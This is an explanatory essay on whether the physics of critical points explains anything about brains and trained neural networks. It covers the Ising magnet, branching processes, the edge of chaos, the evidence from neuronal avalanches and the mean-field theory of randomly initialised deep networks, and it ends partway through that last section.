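# Does the criticality hypothesis explain anything about trained neural networks?

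## What does the criticality hypothesis say?

The criticality hypothesis is the idea that a network of many interacting units, such as a brain or an artificial neural network, works best at the boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour. On one side, activity dies away or settles into a fixed pattern, and on the other, it grows without check or becomes unpredictable. The idea comes from statistical physics, which has a precise theory of such boundaries. Researchers applied it to computation in the late 1980s, and later to neuroscience and deep learning.

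A neuroscience paper, *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, calls the hypothesis "both ambitious and banal". The banal part is that a brain far to one side of the boundary falls silent and a brain far to the other side has seizures, so any brain that perceives and acts must lie somewhere in between. The ambitious part is that it lies at a critical point in the physicist's sense, a special value with measurable consequences. Nearly all the dispute is about the ambitious part, and following it requires the physics.

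### A magnet

As a magnet heats up, its magnetization falls, slowly at first and then steeply, until it vanishes at a specific temperature. Physicists call the magnetic and non-magnetic states phases. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity varied to move the system between phases. Magnetization is the order parameter, the measured quantity that indicates which phase the system is in.

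The standard model of this is the Ising model, in which each point of a lattice has a "spin" of +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins contribute −J to the energy if they agree and +J if they disagree, and the probability of an arrangement falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. Aligned arrangements dominate at low temperature because their energy is low, while disordered ones dominate at high temperature because there are many more of them. Ernst Ising showed in his 1924 thesis that a one-dimensional chain has no transition, and conjectured that the same would hold in higher dimensions. *The Ising model* (Külske, 2025) recounts that Rudolf Peierls disproved this conjecture in 1936, when he proved that the two-dimensional model orders at low temperature, and that Lars Onsager solved that model exactly in 1944. The two-dimensional model's critical temperature is 2.269 J, in units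 where Boltzmann's constant is one.

*The Hobbyhorse of Magnetic Systems* (Ibarra-García-Padilla, Poveda-Cuevas and Malanche-Flores, 2016) gives the exact formula for the magnetization. The average spin is 0.91 at a temperature of 2.0 J, 0.78 at 2.2 J, and 0.61 at 2.26 J, less than half a percent below the critical temperature. From 2.269 J upward it is zero. The magnetization falls continuously, but so steeply near the critical temperature that measurements taken in coarse steps would appear to show a jump. An abrupt-looking curve is therefore not enough to show that a transition is discontinuous.

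Correlations, not the steep slope, make the point critical. The correlation between two spins measures how well one's direction predicts the other's. Above the critical temperature, it falls off exponentially with distance, over a typical distance called the correlation length. The correlation length grows as the temperature approaches the critical value. In two dimensions it is inversely proportional to the remaining gap, so correlations reach ten times further when the gap is ten times smaller. At the critical point itself the correlation length is infinite. Correlations then follow a power law, which means they vary as a fixed power of distance, and no distance is typical. This attracts people who think about brains and computers, because a change in one place can have effects far away.

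Near the critical point other quantities follow power laws too, and the powers are called critical exponents. In the two-dimensional model, the magnetization falls to zero in proportion to the gap to the critical temperature raised to the power 1/8. Külske gives this exponent as 0.3264 in three dimensions and 1/2 in four or more. Experiments on real magnets in the 1970s supported the conjecture that exponents depend only on a few general properties, such as the dimension of space and the kind of spin, and not on the material. Systems that share exponents form a universality class, and they can be very different from one another. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) explains that the gas–liquid transition in fluids has the same exponents as the ferromagnet.

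Universality is the best reason to expect a theory of magnets to be relevant to networks of neurons. But it covers the exponents, not the location of the critical point, which depends on the details of the system. Mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of individual neighbours with their average, puts the critical temperature of the two-dimensional model at 4 J, nearly twice the true value, and gives an exponent of 1/2 instead of 1/8. It is much more accurate when each unit interacts with a great many others, as in a wide neural network.

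Only continuous phase transitions have a critical point. Suppose the same magnet is held below its critical temperature in an external field that points down, and the field is slowly reversed. As the field passes zero, the equilibrium magnetization, which is the order parameter, jumps from a negative value to a positive one. This is a first-order transition, in which the two phases can coexist, as ice and water do at the melting point, and the correlation length stays finite. When the magnet instead crosses its critical temperature with no field, the transition is continuous, so the magnetization doesn't jump, and the correlation length diverges. Even a genuine phase transition in a neural network would therefore not support the idea that networks benefit from being critical if it were first-order.

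Only an infinite system has a sharp transition, whether continuous or first-order. In a finite system every curve is smooth, and the correlation length cannot exceed the size of the system. Finite-size scaling, a method developed by the physicist Kurt Binder, tests for a transition by measuring systems of several sizes and checking whether the change sharpens as theory predicts. For example, the susceptibility, which is the response of the magnetization to a small field, peaks near the critical temperature. The exponents of the two-dimensional magnet imply that doubling the side of the lattice multiplies the height of this peak by about 3.4. At a first-order transition the factor is 4, because the peak grows with the area. If the change is only a smooth crossover, the peak stops growing once the lattice is larger than the correlation length. A steep curve from a system of one size cannot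 distinguish these cases. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (Sandvik, 2011) covers the use of the method for both continuous and first-order transitions.

### Activity that spreads

The simplest model of a network at a boundary is a branching process. Each active unit activates some number of others at the next step and then goes quiet. The average of that number is the branching parameter. Start with 100 active units and the expected number after each step is the previous one times the branching parameter:

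| Step | Branching parameter 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 121 |
| 3 | 73 | 100 | 133 |
| 4 | 66 | 100 | 146 |
| 5 | 59 | 100 | 161 |
| 6 | 53 | 100 | 177 |
| 7 | 48 | 100 | 195 |
| 8 | 43 | 100 | 214 |
| 9 | 39 | 100 | 236 |
| 10 | 35 | 100 | 259 |

The difference is modest after ten steps, but after fifty the first process has an expected half a unit active and the last has more than 11,000, if the network is large enough. A process is subcritical when its branching parameter is below 1 and supercritical when it is above 1. The number of steps over which activity changes by a factor of e (about 2.7) is one divided by the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the branching parameter. That is about 9.5 steps at 0.9, about 100 steps at 0.99, and infinitely many at exactly 1. This time corresponds to the correlation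 length in the magnet.

The table shows averages, which are a poor guide to individual cascades at the critical value. Suppose each unit activates either two others or none, with equal probability, so that the branching parameter is 1. About 86% of cascades that start from a single unit die out within ten steps. The average number of active units stays at one only because the surviving cascades have about seven each at that point. Most cascades are small, a few are very large, and their total sizes follow a power law with exponent 3/2. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (Mora and Bialek, 2010) uses a branching process of this kind to account for neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of neural activity with silence before and after.

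This is a continuous transition. Its order parameter is the probability that a cascade started by one unit never dies out. This probability is zero for branching parameters up to 1, then rises without a jump. In the two-or-none version, it is about 2% at a branching parameter of 1.01 and 18% at 1.1.

### Order and chaos

Criticality also refers to another boundary, which concerns differences rather than amounts. If two copies of a network start in slightly different states, the difference shrinks in the ordered phase until the copies end up alike. In the chaotic phase, it grows until their states are unrelated. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate of this growth, per step or per layer. With an exponent of +0.1 per step, a difference of 0.001 becomes about 0.15 after fifty steps; with −0.1, it becomes less than 0.00001. The edge of chaos is where the largest Lyapunov exponent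 equals zero.

A network could be at one boundary without being at the other. For example, it might always have exactly 100 active units, while which 100 are active is highly sensitive to the starting state. In *Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics*, Dahmen, Grün and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two by whether neurons' activity changes in the same direction. At the avalanche kind of critical point, neurons rise and fall together, so total activity swings widely. Near the edge of chaos, some neurons rise as others fall, so the total can look steady.

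Kanders and Stoop (2016), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, found a network whose burst sizes were critical although it was not at the edge of chaos. They simulated 128 spiking neurons and scaled all the connection strengths by a common factor. At 0.13 large bursts were exponentially rare, at 0.15 there were too many of them, and at 0.139 the burst sizes followed a power law and passed several further tests of criticality. If the network at 0.139 were also at the edge of chaos, the largest Lyapunov exponent should have passed from negative through zero to positive as the factor increased. It was positive in all three networks, at 17.8, 17.8 and 16.4 per second.

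The chaos came from one neuron that fired on its own, but the result was not limited to that set-up. In *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks*, Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues (2017) varied the neurons and the wiring and again found one avalanche critical point with no edge of chaos there. Kanders and Stoop also note that earlier studies had found both transitions together in simplified models, whose units have no dynamics of their own. Most artificial networks have such units, so whether the two transitions occur together in them remains open. A network could also be at both boundaries, as *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) states explicitly. Evidence for one boundary is therefore not by itself evidence for the other, and a claim that a network "is critical" is incomplete unless it specifies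 which boundary is meant.

### How the edge of chaos got its name

According to *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Teuscher, 2022), the physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase "edge of chaos" in the late 1980s. It was first used for cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that each hold one of a few states. At every step, a fixed table called the rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Some rules freeze the grid, some produce apparent noise, and a few, such as Conway's Game of Life, produce patterns that travel and collide and can be made to work as a general-purpose computer.

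Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, wanted to know where the interesting rules lie in the space of possible rules. Langton picked one state as "quiescent" and defined λ (lambda) as the fraction of entries in the rule table that lead to any other state. When λ is near zero, almost every cell becomes quiescent; at the top of its range, all states are equally common in the table. For a row of 128 cells with four states each, the time before the pattern settled was about 2 steps at λ = 0.05, 60 at 0.40, almost 1,000 at 0.45 and about 12,000 at 0.50. It then fell, and at λ = 0.65 the row looked chaotic after about ten steps. The settling time at 0.50 also grew exponentially with the number of cells, whereas at low and high λ the number of cells made no difference.

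Langton argued that a system must store, transmit and modify information to compute. Information does not travel through a frozen system, and a chaotic system does not retain it. Signals can travel far without being lost in noise only near the transition, so Langton expected computation to arise there.

This is a good argument for looking near the transition, but Langton acknowledged its gaps and called the interpretation "only a conjecture at this point". Different routes through the space of rules reached the transition at different values of λ. In a larger survey of two-dimensional automata, the entropy (a measure of how unpredictable a cell is) often jumped straight from a low value to a high one. Langton recognized this as the mark of a first-order transition, although the argument relies mainly on continuous ones. Langton also never measured how well any of these rules performed a computation.

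In a 1988 experiment, Packard evolved cellular automaton rules with a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and mutates candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The rules had to turn a whole row of cells to 1 if more than half of them began as 1, and otherwise to 0. After 100 generations, the rules had gathered around λ = 0.23 and λ = 0.83, close to the two regions, near 0.25 and 0.80, where Packard had located the transition to chaos. Selecting rules for how well they computed seemed to be enough to bring them to the edge of chaos.

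In 1993 Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber reported a similar experiment with quite different results in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*. They ran the evolution 30 times with 100 rules each, and scored every rule on 300 starting patterns of 149 cells. The distribution of final rules peaked at λ = 0.43 and 0.57. About two thirds of Packard's rules were in the regions around the transition, compared with 5 of their 3,000.

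They also argued that good rules for this task must have λ close to one half, whatever behaviour is typical there, because the task treats 0 and 1 alike. A rule with λ below one half turns more neighbourhoods to 0 than to 1, so it will wrongly push some rows with a majority of 1s towards 0, and a rule above one half makes the opposite mistake. A hand-made rule that Packard had cited as an inspiration has λ of exactly one half and scored 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95. That λ is in the middle of the range where the average rule is chaotic, but this rule is not chaotic, since particular rules can be far from average.

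Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield's failure to reproduce Packard's result did not refute a link between computation and phase transitions, as they acknowledged in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, a longer account of the same work. They could not obtain some of Packard's settings, such as the exact mutation rate. They suspected, but did not know, that extra randomness in his algorithm had kept the rules from converging on one half. They also cited one piece of support for the link, James Crutchfield and Karl Young's finding that the patterns from a simple chaotic equation become abruptly richer, in a formal sense, at the onset of chaos. But their result removed the only published experimental evidence that tied λ to success at a task. The lesson for neural networks is that the best setting can depend on the task, and may be near a transition or far from it for reasons unrelated to the transition.

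### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed curve such as tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The number of layers is the depth, and the number of units in a layer is the width. Initialization is the choice of starting weights, normally drawn at random with a variance that the designer sets. Training then uses gradient descent, in which the computer measures the network's error on a set of examples, calculates which direction of small change in each weight would reduce that error, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats, often many thousands of times. The error on those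 examples is the training error, and the error on new examples is the test error. Trainability is whether gradient descent can reduce the training error in reasonable time, and generalization is how well the trained network performs on data outside the training set.

Layers can play the role of the time steps in the earlier sections. If each layer multiplies a signal by 0.9, about half a percent of it remains after fifty layers; if each multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows more than a hundredfold. The same shrinkage or growth can affect gradient descent, which needs information to travel backwards through the same layers to reach the early weights. For very wide networks with random weights, mean-field theory replaces this rough picture with a formula in which the variance of the weights is a control parameter.

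### Four claims, and how to judge them

Applied to artificial networks, the criticality hypothesis comes apart into four claims:

1. Deep networks can be trained only if they start near the boundary.
2. Trained networks sit near the boundary, wherever they started.
3. Networks perform best near the boundary.
4. When a network gains an ability suddenly, during training or because its builders made it larger, it has crossed such a boundary.

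These claims are nearly independent, though people often argue for one and conclude another. If a network needs a critical start but moves far away as it learns, claim 1 is true and claim 2 is false. Networks could also all end near the boundary because gradient descent happens to leave them there, with no benefit to performance. Claim 4 conflicts with claim 2, since a system that stays at a boundary is not crossing it. Claim 3 also faces an objection that critics first raised about living things. *The Edge of Chaos*, an online notebook entry, points out that nervous systems evolved to cause useful actions, not to transmit information or to be flexible in the abstract. Likewise, the state in which a network carries signals best can be a poor one for classifying images.

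For criticality to explain any of this, it must meet the standard set by the magnet, which has four parts. First, the theory must name a control parameter, such as temperature for the magnet, and the order parameter it governs. Second, it must predict where the transition lies before anyone measures it, rather than by fitting a curve afterwards. Third, the transition must sharpen with size in the way its type requires. For a neural network, this means first defining "size", since width, depth and the amount of training data are all candidates and may not behave alike. Fourth, moving the control parameter across the predicted value, while changing as little else as possible, should produce or remove the effect. Claims 3 and 4 probably depend most on this last test, because so many things affect performance.

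Anything short of this is analogy, which may be a useful source of guesses. A power law, a steep curve or a shared vocabulary is only an analogy on its own. Kanders and Stoop point out, for example, that several mechanisms produce power laws without any phase transition. In *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines*, a survey by two independent researchers, Stephenson and Macomber (2026) compare the correlation length of a magnet with measures from cardiology, finance and machine learning. They argue that all of these measures detect the same critical signatures, but acknowledge that some pairs are not mathematically equivalent.

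Simple arithmetic is also enough to show, without statistical physics, that a signal can survive a hundred layers only if each layer multiplies it by something close to 1. Calling this value a critical point adds something only if the theory predicts what the arithmetic does not: where the boundary lies for a given activation function, how fast the usable depth grows as a network approaches it, or which exponents different networks share.

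## How strong is the evidence that brains are critical?

Most measurements that people cite for the criticality hypothesis come from living neurons. This research grew after John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz published an experiment in 2003, and researchers still disagree about what the experiment showed.

### Avalanches in a dish

Beggs and Plenz took thin slices from the part of the rat cortex that handles touch and grew them for about four weeks on grids of 60 electrodes, spaced 0.2 mm apart. Each electrode picked up the summed voltage of many nearby neurons, and a sharp dip in that voltage meant that neurons there had fired together. Seven slices gave 70 hours of recordings. Beggs and Plenz divided the time into bins of a few milliseconds and defined a neuronal avalanche as a run of consecutive bins that each contain at least one dip, with an empty bin before and after. An avalanche's size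 is the number of electrodes that recorded a dip, and its duration is the number of bins.

The probability of an avalanche was proportional to its size raised to the power −3/2, so an avalanche of 40 electrodes was about an eighth as likely as one of 10. The probability of a given duration followed a power law with an exponent of about −2, then fell faster for the longest avalanches. Beggs and Plenz also estimated the branching parameter from the first two bins of each avalanche. It was 1.04 ± 0.19 for avalanches that began at one electrode and 0.90 for those that began at several.

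A critical branching process gives the same three exponents. When each cascade starts from one unit and the branching parameter is 1, the chance that a cascade is still alive after T steps falls roughly as 1/T. The chance that it ends at step T therefore falls as 1/T², which gives the duration exponent of 2. Since the average over all cascades stays at one active unit, the survivors must have about T active units each. Adding these up over T steps gives a total size of about T². A cascade larger than s is therefore one that lasted longer than about √s steps, and the chance of that falls as 1/√s. The chance of a size of exactly s then falls as s to the power −3/2.

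Two interventions made the match more convincing. When Beggs and Plenz shifted the recorded dips at random by up to 4 milliseconds, the branching parameter fell to 0.7, so the value near 1 depended on fine timing. When they added picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition between neurons, the power law broke down, and most avalanches were either tiny or spread over the whole grid, as in epileptic tissue.

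The measured exponents depend on the width of the time bins chosen for the analysis, because wide bins merge separate avalanches and narrow ones split them. Beggs and Plenz made a principled choice, the average interval between successive dips on the grid (about 4 milliseconds), and at that width the size exponent and the branching parameter both matched their critical values. But when Viola Priesemann and colleagues analysed recordings from electrodes deep in human brains, in *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* (2013), the fitted size exponent fell from 3.1 to 1.3 as they widened the bins more than a hundredfold. The distribution looked like a power law at every width. Klaus, Yu and Plenz had already shown, in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* (2011), that a power law fits avalanche sizes better than an exponential,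 lognormal or gamma distribution. The power-law shape is therefore fairly secure, but the exponent of 3/2 is not, and neither identifies what produces the distribution.

### A stricter test

Several later experiments found size exponents other than 3/2, and researchers turned to the way the exponents relate to one another. The reasoning that leads from a duration exponent of 2 to a size exponent of 3/2 works for other values too. Suppose the average size of an avalanche grows as its duration raised to some power, the growth exponent, which is 2 for the branching process. Then scale-free avalanches should obey

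growth exponent = (duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1).

This crackling-noise relation comes from a theory of systems, such as certain magnets, that respond to a slow push with bursts of many sizes. It is a stricter test than looking for one power law because three fitted numbers have to agree.

Friedman, Ito and colleagues (2012), in *Universal Critical Dynamics in High Resolution Neuronal Avalanche Data*, tested ten slices of rat cortex on a denser grid of 512 electrodes, which could pick out between 100 and 340 individual neurons per slice. Two slices satisfied the relation and passed a harder test. At a critical point, long and short avalanches should have the same average shape once their durations and heights are rescaled, with no adjustable parameters, and in these two slices the rescaled curves overlapped. The other eight were subcritical or supercritical. This supports the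 conclusion that cultured cortex can be near a critical point, although most of these slices were not.

Antonio Fontenele and colleagues tested the relation in living rats in 2019. They used urethane, an anaesthetic under which the cortex drifts between states where neurons fire together and states where they fire independently. When they sorted the recordings by how much the overall firing rate varied, the relation held at an intermediate level of variability. Carvalho, Fontenele and colleagues found nearly the same result in five more rats in *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* (2021).

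| | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Growth exponent, predicted | Growth exponent, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process (theory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two rat slices, Friedman and colleagues | 1.6 ± 0.2 | 1.7 ± 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.3 ± 0.05 |
| Anaesthetized rats, Fontenele's 2019 study | 1.52 ± 0.09 | 1.7 ± 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.28 ± 0.03 |
| Five more rats, Carvalho and colleagues | 1.54 ± 0.12 | 1.73 ± 0.18 | 1.35 | 1.30 ± 0.02 |

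The predictions agree with the measurements within their errors, but for the slices this is a weak test, because errors of 0.2 in both exponents make the prediction uncertain by about 0.5. In the rats, as firing became more variable, the predicted growth exponent fell and the measured one rose. Two such curves will cross somewhere if their ranges overlap, so the crossing alone is modest evidence of criticality. The anaesthetized cortex also passed through the state where the exponents matched rather than staying there.

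A 2019 study from Keith Hengen's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis comes closer to showing that a brain returns to a critical state. Zhengyu Ma, Hengen and colleagues recorded individual neurons in the visual cortex of freely moving rats over many days, and estimated distance from criticality using the gap between the predicted and measured growth exponents. When they deprived one eye of sight, the critical statistics broke down, then returned within a day or two. This is stronger evidence than a single measurement, because the experimenters disturbed the system and saw it recover. But some process may have restored the balance between excitation and inhibition for other reasons, and the avalanche statistics may have recovered as a by-product.

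That study depends entirely on the crackling-noise relation. In a 2019 WashU news article, *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, Hengen acknowledged that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise" and called the relation "the only true signature of criticality".

### Bursts without a network

Random noise can also produce the relation. The relation can be derived from power laws for burst size and duration, with size growing as a power of duration, and without assuming a phase transition. A random walk meets these conditions, although it has no interacting parts. If a quantity moves up or down by a small random step at each moment, each stretch it spends above zero can be treated as a burst. The burst durations have an exponent of 3/2, and burst size, the area under the curve, grows as duration to the power 3/2. The size exponent is 4/3, and (3/2 − 1)/(4/3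 − 1) is 3/2, as the relation requires.

Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe applied this objection to neurons in papers from 2010 and 2017. In their later models, the units do not influence one another, and each fires at random at a rate that follows a shared, fluctuating signal. A burst lasts as long as the signal stays high, so the bursts' statistics come from the signal, and someone who records only the spikes finds power laws that satisfy the relation. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* similarly argues that a population of neurons driven by a few hidden variables can show critical avalanches without fine tuning.

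Researchers disagree about what Touboul and Destexhe established. Carvalho and colleagues credit them with proposing the relation as a test that non-critical models should fail, while Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra's *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) cites the 2017 paper as showing that non-critical models can pass it. The random walk supports the second reading.

There are good replies to this objection, at least for slices. A slice in a dish is cut off from the senses and other brain regions, so any shared drive has to arise within it. The effect of a slow shared signal should also persist when the timing of each dip is shifted by 4 milliseconds, yet that shift lowered the branching parameter from about 1 to 0.7. Beggs replied more generally in 2022 that evidence of criticality in real neural tissue must come from collective behaviour, with long-lasting correlations,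 and must support information processing. Independent units with a common drive fail the first condition. In an awake animal, however, the senses constantly provide a shared drive, so the objection is stronger there, where the hypothesis matters most.

### Recording a few neurons out of many

Since 2009, Priesemann and colleagues have also objected that an electrode array records only a few hundred neurons among millions. When an avalanche passes through unrecorded neurons, the recorded ones go quiet, and one large avalanche looks like several small ones. The measured exponents therefore depend on how much of the network the experimenters record.

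Carvalho and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They simulated a network of 100,000 neurons with a known critical point of the branching type, where the exponents for size, duration and growth are 1.5, 2 and 2. They then analysed only 100 of the neurons, in the same way as the rat data, and the apparent exponents were 1.65, 1.87 and 1.34. The growth exponent of about 1.3 in the rats is therefore compatible with a branching process. The simulations matched the rats only when the strength of inhibition was within about 2% of its critical value. This match is one of the better arguments for criticality in the cortex, because the researchers could locate the model's transition independently.

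In the same simulations, with bins of 1 millisecond and about a tenth of the neurons recorded, the crackling relation failed even at the critical point. It held again only when nearly every neuron was included. A critical network can therefore fail the crackling test, which a random walk can pass. Carvalho and colleagues also point to recordings of summed voltage from turtle cortex. These should be less affected by this sampling problem, but they still gave exponents unlike those of a branching process, which the model of Carvalho and colleagues does not explain. Friedman and colleagues explained the low growth exponent differently. Their simulations gave 1.3 with the connection strengths estimated from the slice, and 2.0 when every pair of neurons had the same strength.

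### A brain that receives input

Exact criticality also conflicts with brains receiving input. Suppose each active unit activates m others on average, where m is the branching parameter, and outside input adds h active units at every step. Activity is steady at the level A where A = mA + h, which gives A = h/(1 − m). At m = 1, activity instead grows by h at every step without limit. A patch of cortex with steady activity and some outside input must therefore have a branching parameter below 1, and the difference, 1 − m, equals the share of its activity that comes from outside. If that share is 2%, the parameter is 0.98 and activity would fade over about 50 steps if the input stopped. If the share is half, activity would fade in one or two steps.

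Physicists call a driven network quasi-critical when it is as near to the transition as its input allows. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (2023) treats this as a separate category from both ordinary criticality and the versions in which a network tunes itself. Without this category, the hypothesis would fail because input keeps a driven network from sitting exactly at the transition. A quasi-critical network has large correlations and responds strongly to small inputs, but need not show the exponents of any universality class. *Simulating neural network criticality and resource dynamics with Rydberg gases* (Mischke, Ott and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for biological networks whose exponents vary from one experiment to another while the relation between them holds. If the exponents are free to vary, their values can no longer refute the theory.

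### Does a critical brain work better?

Beggs and Plenz also simulated small networks with three or four layers of 6 to 14 units each, and measured how much information the output pattern carried about the input pattern. Information transmission peaked at a branching parameter of 1.1 on average, and the peak moved towards 1.04 as the layers got wider. Transmission is worse at low values because the input fades before it reaches the last layer, and at high values because nearly every output unit is active regardless of the input.

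Dynamic range is the span between the weakest and the strongest stimulus that a network's responses can tell apart. It should be largest near criticality, because weak stimuli die out in a subcritical network and the network's own activity masks them in a supercritical one. Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, tested this by stimulating the whiskers of anaesthetized rats. Dynamic range was largest in an intermediate cortical state, between weakly correlated activity and large, strongly correlated swings. The researchers observed natural shifts between states and also changed the state by altering inhibition, which makes this stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

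Which state is best depends on what the animal needs to do. In *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* (2017), researchers kept a turtle's eye, still attached to its brain, in darkness and then suddenly showed it a movie. The visual cortex responded with a strong burst that was far from critical, then adapted to a steady state near criticality. It was better at detecting the stimulus during the burst, and better at telling stimuli apart once it had adapted.

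Sipling and colleagues add that studies of this kind generally show good performance and scale-free avalanches occurring together, which can happen without a critical point. They also cite Jens Wilting and Priesemann's proposal that a brain may only need to perform well enough for the task, after which saving energy matters more.

### Set point or phase?

The most ambitious recent defence is a 2025 review in *Neuron* by Hengen and Woodrow Shew, a physicist at the University of Arkansas and a co-author of the whisker study. They argue that criticality is a homeostatic set point, a state that a healthy brain keeps returning to, much like normal body temperature. In the preprint, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, they start from the evolutionary pressure on brains to compute well, and suggest that many processes, including development and plasticity, might converge on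 the same optimum. Hengen made a stronger claim in WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*: "Brains need to reach criticality to think, remember and learn."

Hengen and Shew's review surveys more than 300 studies, according to The Transmitter (2025), which interviewed them both on its podcast. They argue that many of the studies that did not find criticality would probably find it, or something near it, with modern methods. That is plausible, because binning and sampling change the exponents so much. But the same doubts about method should also apply to the positive results, many of which used the same bins and the same small samples.

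Sipling and colleagues agree that power laws are found throughout cortical activity, but argue that a critical point isn't needed to explain them. Neurons use up resources, such as the chemical fuel ATP and the packets of neurotransmitter at their synapses, which recover far more slowly than neurons fire. The level of resources in each place therefore reflects past activity there, which the researchers call "memory". They argue that when fast activity and slow resources affect each other, distant regions can become correlated throughout a phase, meaning a broad range of conditions, and not only at its edge.

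Sipling and colleagues' main evidence for a phase rather than a critical point is a simulation in *Memory in neural activity* (Sun, Sipling and colleagues, 2024). It used a standard model of cortical activity on a square lattice and varied the ratio between the time scales of the resources and of the activity. Below a ratio of about 25 there was little activity, and above about 82 it never stopped. In between, avalanche sizes fitted power laws and avalanches reached across the lattice. Sipling and colleagues argue that with a critical point, the power laws should disappear soon after the ratio moves away from one value. The result supports a phase only if this range stays wide as the lattice grows, because in a small system even a true critical point appears spread over a range of ratios. They concede that nobody has yet worked out the full phase diagram of such models, and they prefer a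 phase partly on grounds of simplicity.

The recovery that Ma and Hengen saw fits both accounts. If closing an eye upsets the slow resources, the power laws should return once the resources settle, whether or not there is a critical point. The simulations do not settle the question either, since Carvalho's model matches its data only within a few percent of a critical point, while Sun's produces power laws over more than a threefold range. Sipling and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish the two accounts. The sugar-like compound 2-deoxyglucose slows ATP production, so adding it to a culture in small doses should slow the recovery of resources step by step. If cortex is at a critical point, the avalanche sizes should soon stop following a power law, but if it is in a broad phase, the power law should survive many doses.

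Mischke and colleagues give an example of more complete evidence from a cloud of ultracold atoms. A laser lets each excited atom excite others at a certain distance, much as one neuron triggers another. The density of the cloud is the control parameter and the rate of excitations is the order parameter. A calculation with no fitted parameters predicted the density at which activity would rise sharply, and the measurements agreed well across much of the range. Near that density, the avalanches followed power laws, approximately obeyed the crackling-noise relation and had the same shape after rescaling.

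Researchers studying brains have mostly measured avalanches and have much less ability to adjust the control parameter. *Does the brain's E:I balance really shape long-range temporal correlations?* describes the ratio of excitation to inhibition as the most popular candidate for that parameter. Drugs can shift the ratio, and in 2005 Clayton Haldeman and Beggs used them to push cultures into states with too many or too few large avalanches. In *Being critical of criticality in the brain*, Beggs and Timme (2012) treat this as evidence for a critical state between the two. But the drugs control the ratio too coarsely to distinguish a critical point from a narrow phase. There is therefore good evidence that cortex can operate between fading and runaway activity, with correlations over long distances, but weak evidence that it sits at a critical point.

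### From brains to artificial networks

Artificial networks are less robust and efficient than brains, and Mischke and colleagues suggest this might mean that operating near a critical point is crucial for these properties. But brains and artificial networks differ in many other ways, such as energy supply, learning rule and constant feedback, any of which could be responsible. Even if evolution did tune brains to a critical point, gradient descent need not do the same to artificial networks, since it reduces error on a training set and has no slow resources or homeostasis to maintain.

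The avalanche evidence concerns the branching kind of critical point, whereas the theory of deep networks mostly concerns the edge of chaos. An avalanche is a burst of activity with silence before and after it. Many artificial units have no silent state, so avalanches have no obvious counterpart in them until someone chooses a threshold. The exponents measured in brains also vary with the preparation and the analysis, so there is no settled set to apply to artificial networks.

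The brain research still gives a reason to look for criticality in trained neural networks, and a warning about methods. Beggs and Plenz found that activity in their slices rarely returned to an electrode within the same avalanche, so it spread much as it would through a layered network. They also used layered networks to simulate information transmission. A power law or a satisfied crackling-noise relation would be as ambiguous in an artificial network as it is in a brain, but the artificial network is far easier to examine. An experimenter can record every unit, which avoids distortion from subsampling, set the variance of the weights to any value, and build the same network at ten widths.

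## Why does an untrained deep network have a critical point?

Before training, a wide network's weights are random, and its behaviour follows from a short calculation, as a magnet's does from the Ising model. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, did this calculation and found a transition between order and chaos. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, then worked out how many layers a signal can cross on either side of that transition. The calculation needs only the rule that the variances of independent random numbers add.

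### One input

In a fully connected network with N units per layer, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias to get its pre-activation, then applies the activation function φ. The initial weights and biases are random draws from Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with mean zero, and the variance is σw²/N for weights and σb² for biases. Dividing by N keeps the pre-activations about the same size however wide the network is. The size of the signal in a layer, q, is the average squared pre-activation.

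Each unit in the next layer adds up N independent random terms and a bias. The variance of its pre-activation is therefore σw² times the average squared output of the current layer, plus σb². In a very wide layer, the average over units equals the average over a bell curve of variance q, which gives the variance map:

q in the next layer = σw² E[φ(√q ζ)²] + σb²

Here ζ is a random number from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and E[…] means the average over ζ.

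For tanh with nonzero biases, repeating this map takes q to a single steady value, q*, whatever the size of the input. This happens because tanh flattens large signals and the biases raise small ones. With σw² = 1.76 and σb² = 0.05, for example, q* is 0.57. At that value the average of tanh² is 0.295, and 1.76 × 0.295 + 0.05 ≈ 0.57. Poole and colleagues found that the signal often settles within four layers, and that individual simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer followed the calculation closely.

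After a few layers, the size of the signal carries almost no information about the input. The network retains only information about how its inputs differ from one another.

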